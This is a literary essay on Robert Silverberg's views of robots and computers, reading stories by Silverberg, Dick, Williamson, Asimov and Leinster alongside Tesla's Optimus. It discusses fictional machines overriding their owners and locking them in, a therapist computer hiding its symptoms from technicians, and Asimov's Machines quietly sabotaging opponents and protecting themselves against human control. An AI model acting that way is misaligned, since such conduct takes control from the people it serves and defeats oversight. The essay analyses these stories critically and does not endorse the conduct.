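The weakest step in the narrator's argument is the claim that the machine would be smarter than people. Composing well shows only that it can compose, and he gives no reason to think it would surpass people at anything else. He also changes his first premise. Just before he tears up the diagram, he thinks that art is a function of human beings, but in his defence he calls it a function of intelligent beings. On the first version, the machine could not make art, so it could not have taken art from composers. On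 the second, he has tried to prevent a new kind of mind from existing, and it never occurs to him that such a mind might have any claim on him. He hasn't killed anyone, since no such mind existed yet, but he casually remarks that if he had understood the circuit sooner, he would have put Macauley into the incinerator after it.

When the narrator thought the circuit would replace only interpreters, he planned to keep it quiet until Kolfmann died, then publish it and retire into obscurity, so it is not quite fair to dismiss him as a man protecting his job. He balks only when he sees that it would replace composers too. An instrument that someone has to play is different from a machine that works without anyone, and Kolfmann's late triumph depends on that difference. Yet Kolfmann had also said that machines had killed art, and the narrator called him a reactionary and then proved him wrong.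 The narrator doesn't consider that composers might adapt as Kolfmann did. Tearing up the diagram also achieved nothing, because Macauley has already redrawn it.

Asimov's laws would not stop a machine from making its owners unnecessary. A machine that writes symphonies can obey every order it gets, and it injures nobody unless hurt feelings count as injury, as they do for the robot in "Liar!" Asimov was content for sufficiently intelligent machines to replace humanity, so he might have accepted the narrator's argument without being upset by it.

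### What Silverberg said for himself

Silverberg seems to have shared the narrator's worry. In his note introducing "The Macauley Circuit" in *Men and Machines*, he describes the computers of 1968 as oversized adding machines that mindlessly follow instructions, but says that computers able to write their own programs are "uncomfortably close". He almost equates such computers with ones that can think, making much the same leap from originality to intelligence as his narrator. In the note to the next story, he counts "The Macauley Circuit" among the many stories in which machines take over.

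Silverberg is less likely to have shared the narrator's remedy of smashing computers. He gave the narrator the last word, but he also gave him the remark about the incinerator and made his sabotage useless. In his later note on Fantastic Fiction, Silverberg calls the story "an intelligent consideration of some of the problems" that computers were likely to bring, without endorsing their destruction. Still, he chose to revise and reprint the story thirteen years after writing it, so it is better evidence of his views than most of his 1950s magazine work.

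The introduction to the anthology is the best guide to his views at the time, and it consists largely of questions. Silverberg asks whether cars, telephones and elevators have sapped people's vigour, whether life loses some essential quality when it becomes too easy, and whether creatures of metal and plastic will one day inherit the earth. He answers none of these questions and says the stories are not meant as sermons. He does make the fairly mild claim that people need their machines, fear them, and have only begun to cope with the problems they create. He also makes fun of writers who attack the machine age on an electric typewriter in an air-conditioned room.

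His worry about dependence is more concrete. In his introduction to a George O. Smith story about a breakdown in a teleportation network, he recalls the blackout of November 1965, when a minor technical fault cut off power to thirty million people in the north-eastern United States. The machines that failed had no minds or ambitions, but people had arranged their lives so that they could not do without them.

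Silverberg followed his own story about obsolescence in the anthology with Brian Aldiss's "But Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958), in which farm machines hear that the human race has died out and set off to run things for themselves, quarrelling all the way. He told readers that Aldiss's story "indicates that man may somehow endure despite everything". The anthology ends with Williamson's "With Folded Hands ...", in which the machines cause trouble by working perfectly.

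## Machines that do harm, and the essays on Asimov's laws

Silverberg had written a comedy about much the same trouble ten years before he closed *Men and Machines* with Williamson's story. In "The Iron Chancellor" (1958), the Carmichaels, an overweight family of four, buy a discounted household robot to cook and watch their calories. The robot, which they call Bismarck, restricts their food and ignores them when they change their minds. The son damages it while trying to adjust it, and Bismarck then shuts the family in the house so they can't break their diet.

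Bismarck is pursuing, without malice, a goal that the Carmichaels gave it and no longer want, and after the botched repair they cannot stop it. Asimov's First Law would even give it a reasonable defence, because overeating harms people. Silverberg was writing to order in those years and probably did not mean the story as a criticism of Asimov. Still, the joke works only if the reader sides with the family, even though the robot is right about their weight.

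Silverberg wrote "Going Down Smooth" (1968) when he was choosing his own subjects, so it is better evidence. Its narrator is a computer that works as a psychotherapist and insists that it is not mad. It has visions and has had abusive outbursts at its patients. Technicians overhaul it and send it back to work, but the visions continue and it has learned to keep quiet about them. The most likely cause is its job, because it listens to disturbed people's misery all day and has nobody to talk to about its own. The technicians add to the danger by assuming it is well once it behaves properly, and new patients go on confiding in it.

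Silverberg never shows what the robot pope thinks, but here a machine narrates the whole story. This machine has no human original, unlike his simulated Pizarro and Socrates, and it can suffer. A reader may well pity it and still not want it as a therapist. The story is the clearest sign in his fiction that he could sympathize with a machine, though the narrator is unreliable and Silverberg plays much of its distress for dark comedy.

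### Robots built to kill

In "Non-Asimovian Robots" (December 2015), Silverberg gives his readers a mock exam question, asking them to compare and contrast the Three Laws of Robotics with a passage from Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953). In the passage, small metal spheres with blades rush at a Russian soldier. He shoots at the first two, but a third runs up his body and cuts his throat.

Dick set the story near the end of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans have retreated to the Moon and left the fighting to robots called claws, which underground factories build without human help. Nobody steers the claws in the story, though Silverberg calls them remote-controlled. American soldiers wear a tab that keeps them away. The factories then begin to design new models by themselves. One looks like a wounded soldier and another like a small boy with a teddy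 bear, and people let them into their bunkers out of pity. These models kill Americans as well as Russians. By the end, the hero has unwittingly helped one of them leave for the Moon base, and he notices that the robots have begun making weapons to use against each other.

Silverberg himself pairs Asimov with Dick, and the pairing shows a weak point in Asimov's optimism. Asimov expected builders to put in safeguards because they would know how to. The builders in Dick's "Second Variety" do know how, but their safeguard, the tab, protects only their own side. The first killings are intended, since the army wanted a machine that kills. Asimov had come close to this problem with the weakened First Law of "Little Lost Robot", but he treated that as a dangerous exception, whereas a robot that obeyed the First Law would be useless to Dick's army.

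In 2020, the online magazine Blood Knife made a similar complaint about real weapons. It said that Asimov's laws now read like the history of another world, one in which people would find a press release for armed drone swarms abhorrent. The laws could only restrain robots whose makers chose to install them.

Silverberg returned to the subject in early 2021 with a column called "One Hundred Years of Robots", a century after *R.U.R.* opened in Prague in January 1921. He then wrote the introduction to *Robots Through the Ages* (2023), which reprints both "Second Variety" and "With Folded Hands ...". According to a reader's review on Goodreads, his co-editor, Schmidt, wrote the notes on the individual stories, and most of them draw out how much people and robots depend on each other. That was also Silverberg's theme in 1968. We can learn a little more about Silverberg from the choice of stories,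 since he had picked Williamson's story when he was editing alone and put his name to another book that included it fifty-five years later.

### Guarding people from harm

In his column for November/December 2024, Silverberg called Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) "probably the best story ever written about robots". At the start of the story, Underhill, who sells simple household machines in a small town, comes home to find that competitors have opened a shop. They are small black robots called humanoids, far better than anything he stocks, and they offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They soon replace the police and the bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. Then they forbid anything that might hurt someone and watch everyone to enforce the ban.

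Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids. A discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he built them to look after the survivors. He also made sure that no human could misuse them, so nobody can stop them now, including Sledge. He and Underhill try to destroy the machinery that controls them, and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up happy, with no memory of his former life. Underhill hurriedly assures them that he is happy too. On the drive home he sits with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

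Several critics have compared this story with Asimov's work. Troynovant contrasts the robots of the Frankenstein complex with the story's humanoids, whose eagerness to help is a subtler threat. Publishers Weekly recommends the story particularly to readers who know the Three Laws, and says it carries a benign rule to its logical conclusion. William H. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* treats the story as an example of science fiction writers answering one another. He wrote this appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018. None of these comparisons is known to come from Silverberg.

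The resemblance to Asimov lies in the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. A robot therefore has to watch over people and step in, not just avoid injuring them. People can't use the Second Law to refuse this protection, because a robot must put protecting them before obeying them. If a man tells his robot to stay at home while he goes climbing, it can obey only if it expects him to come back safely.

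How much freedom that leaves him depends on how serious a danger has to be before it overrides an order. In Asimov's stories the laws work as forces of varying strength, so a firm order can presumably outweigh a slight risk. But in "Little Lost Robot" the robots keep dragging people out of mild radiation, which suggests that the threshold can be very low. The humanoids have hardly any threshold. Williamson's directive lists serving and obeying before guarding people, but in practice guarding them overrides both.

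This gets worse as robots improve, even if the rule stays the same. A dim robot leaves its owner fairly free because it fails to foresee most of the accidents he might have. A clever one foresees more of them, and once every house has humanoids, they can prevent nearly all accidents.

Having the robots count the loss of freedom as a harm and weigh it against other harms would not necessarily solve the problem. The humanoids notice that people are miserable, but they treat the misery as something wrong with the person and remove it with drugs or surgery. Sledge no longer objects to the Prime Directive after his operation, so as far as the humanoids can tell, the operation has done him good. Neither Williamson's rule nor Asimov's allows a person to accept a risk on his own behalf.

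Unlike the Prime Directive, Asimov's laws begin with a separate ban on injuring anyone. Cutting out a man's memories looks like an injury, so an Asimov robot ought to refuse. But I would not rely much on this protection if the robot could define the laws' terms itself.

A robot that counts unhappiness as harm could regard the operation as treatment, much as a human surgeon does not regard an incision as assault.

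Williamson's own explanation had little to do with Asimov. In a 1991 interview he said that he wrote the story in the shadow of the atom bomb, working from the idea that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so afraid for him that she kept him too long in a crib. He felt trapped by people he loved and so could not hate. This may be why the humanoids are so hard to fight. Underhill can't accuse them of bad intentions, because they take everything from him for his own good.

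### Asimov's benevolent Machines

Asimov imagined a similar loss of control three years later and presented it as good news. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in his *I, Robot* (1950), four giant computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. They should not make mistakes, but small problems have appeared, such as a surplus of steel and delays on a canal. Stephen Byerley, the politician from "Evidence", now heads the world government. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw the society.

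The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him not to bother. The Machines expect disobedience and allow for it in their calculations, so the errors must be deliberate. Each one takes a little influence or a good position from some opponent of the Machines. Calvin reasons that the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they protect themselves first, doing as little harm to anyone as they can. Blood Knife says that Asimov formulated his "Zeroth Law" here. The principle is in the story, but he gave it that name only in a much later novel, *Robots and Empire* (1985).

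Byerley is horrified to learn that humanity has lost control of its future. Calvin replies that it never had control, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces and wars it did not understand. She thinks the change may be wonderful.

Her case is reasonable. Protecting the species leaves far more room for ordinary life than protecting every person from every accident. The Machines do not follow people around the house, and a man can presumably still climb a mountain, because breaking his leg would not threaten humanity. But protecting the species also gives the Machines a reason to sacrifice individuals, which the original First Law would not allow. In the story they harm only a few people's careers, though nothing in the principle guarantees that the harm will always be so small.

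Calvin's confidence also depends on the Machines being right about what is good for people. She admits that humans do not know what that is, but says the Machines do. They will not explain it because that might hurt human pride, so nobody can check whether they are right. Underhill at least knows what has happened to him, while most people in Asimov's world do not know that the Machines now decide for them.

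### Optimus

In the 2024 column, Silverberg reportedly suggested that Optimus Generation 2, a humanoid robot Tesla had introduced in December 2023, was the realisation of Williamson's humanoids, including their worst drawbacks. The column, published when he was eighty-nine, contains his most direct known statement of alarm about an actual robot.

Optimus has since become more important to Tesla. Deseret News (2026) reported in March that the company had announced it would stop building two of its car models to concentrate on the robot. The newspaper described humanoid robots as about to become more common, so large-scale production was still mainly a plan.

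Tesla's Optimus most resembles Williamson's humanoids commercially. Tesla wants to sell a general-purpose, human-shaped machine that can take over people's work, and Underhill's town gives way first through convenience and competition. Optimus is less like the humanoids in the ways that make the story most frightening. They are better than people at every job, they all act on one directive to protect, and no owner can overrule them. Optimus would need all three traits to be dangerous in the same way. A robot that obeys its owner, or the company that supplies its software, raises the more familiar worry about what those people will tell it to do, which is closer to "Second Variety".

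Deseret News also describes a robot from the Chinese company Unitree that went viral in May 2025 when it malfunctioned and appeared to attack its handlers. The newspaper comments that any new technology can be expected to malfunction. Asimov would probably have agreed and asked for better engineering. But better engineering would not solve the problem Williamson raises, because his robots do exactly what their inventor designed them to do.

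### Search engines and chatbots

Silverberg has been much warmer about machines that supply information. In "Borges, Leinster, Google" (April/May 2014), he calls Google's search engine essential to modern life and says that without it we might "drown in our own data". He mentions criticism of the company's expansion but sets it aside, and notes that he owns no Google stock. In 1968 the great blackout had led him to worry about people who could not do without their machines, but here he describes himself as one of them, using the search engine "day in, day out", and is grateful for it.

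The Leinster of the title is Murray Leinster, whose story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) is about home terminals, called logics, linked to a vast store of information. One logic, Joe, has a manufacturing fault that makes it too helpful. It starts answering any question for anyone, including how to commit crimes and get away with them, until a repairman tracks it down and switches it off. Like Bismarck, Joe does harm by giving people what they asked for, but Joe's users go on wanting it, and the harm falls on other people.

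Silverberg has returned to Leinster's story repeatedly. The archive of Asimov's Science Fiction lists his December 2008 column as "A Logic Named Will", a play on Leinster's real name, Will Jenkins. According to the Author Wars catalogue entry *A Logic Named Joe*, he discussed the story again in the September/October 2024 issue, where his column was "The Man Who Saw the Future".

Joe now looks more like a chatbot than a search engine, because it works out answers that nobody had stored. But there is no well-documented statement by Silverberg about chatbots or the language models behind them. His column "I Didn't Write It" appeared in January/February 2024, in the same issue as Sheila Williams's editorial "Chat GPT and Me", but the column's title alone doesn't show what he thinks of chatbots.

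Despite its title, Silverberg's late 2025 column *Science Fiction Predicts the Future* never mentions artificial intelligence. In it, he tells the story of Richard Hoen, a reader who wrote to *Astounding* in 1948 to review an issue dated a year ahead, whose contents he had made up. John W. Campbell, the editor, quietly asked the writers Hoen had named to produce stories with the right titles, and in November 1949 he published the issue almost exactly as predicted. Silverberg had bought it as a schoolboy and wondered why the contents page looked so familiar.
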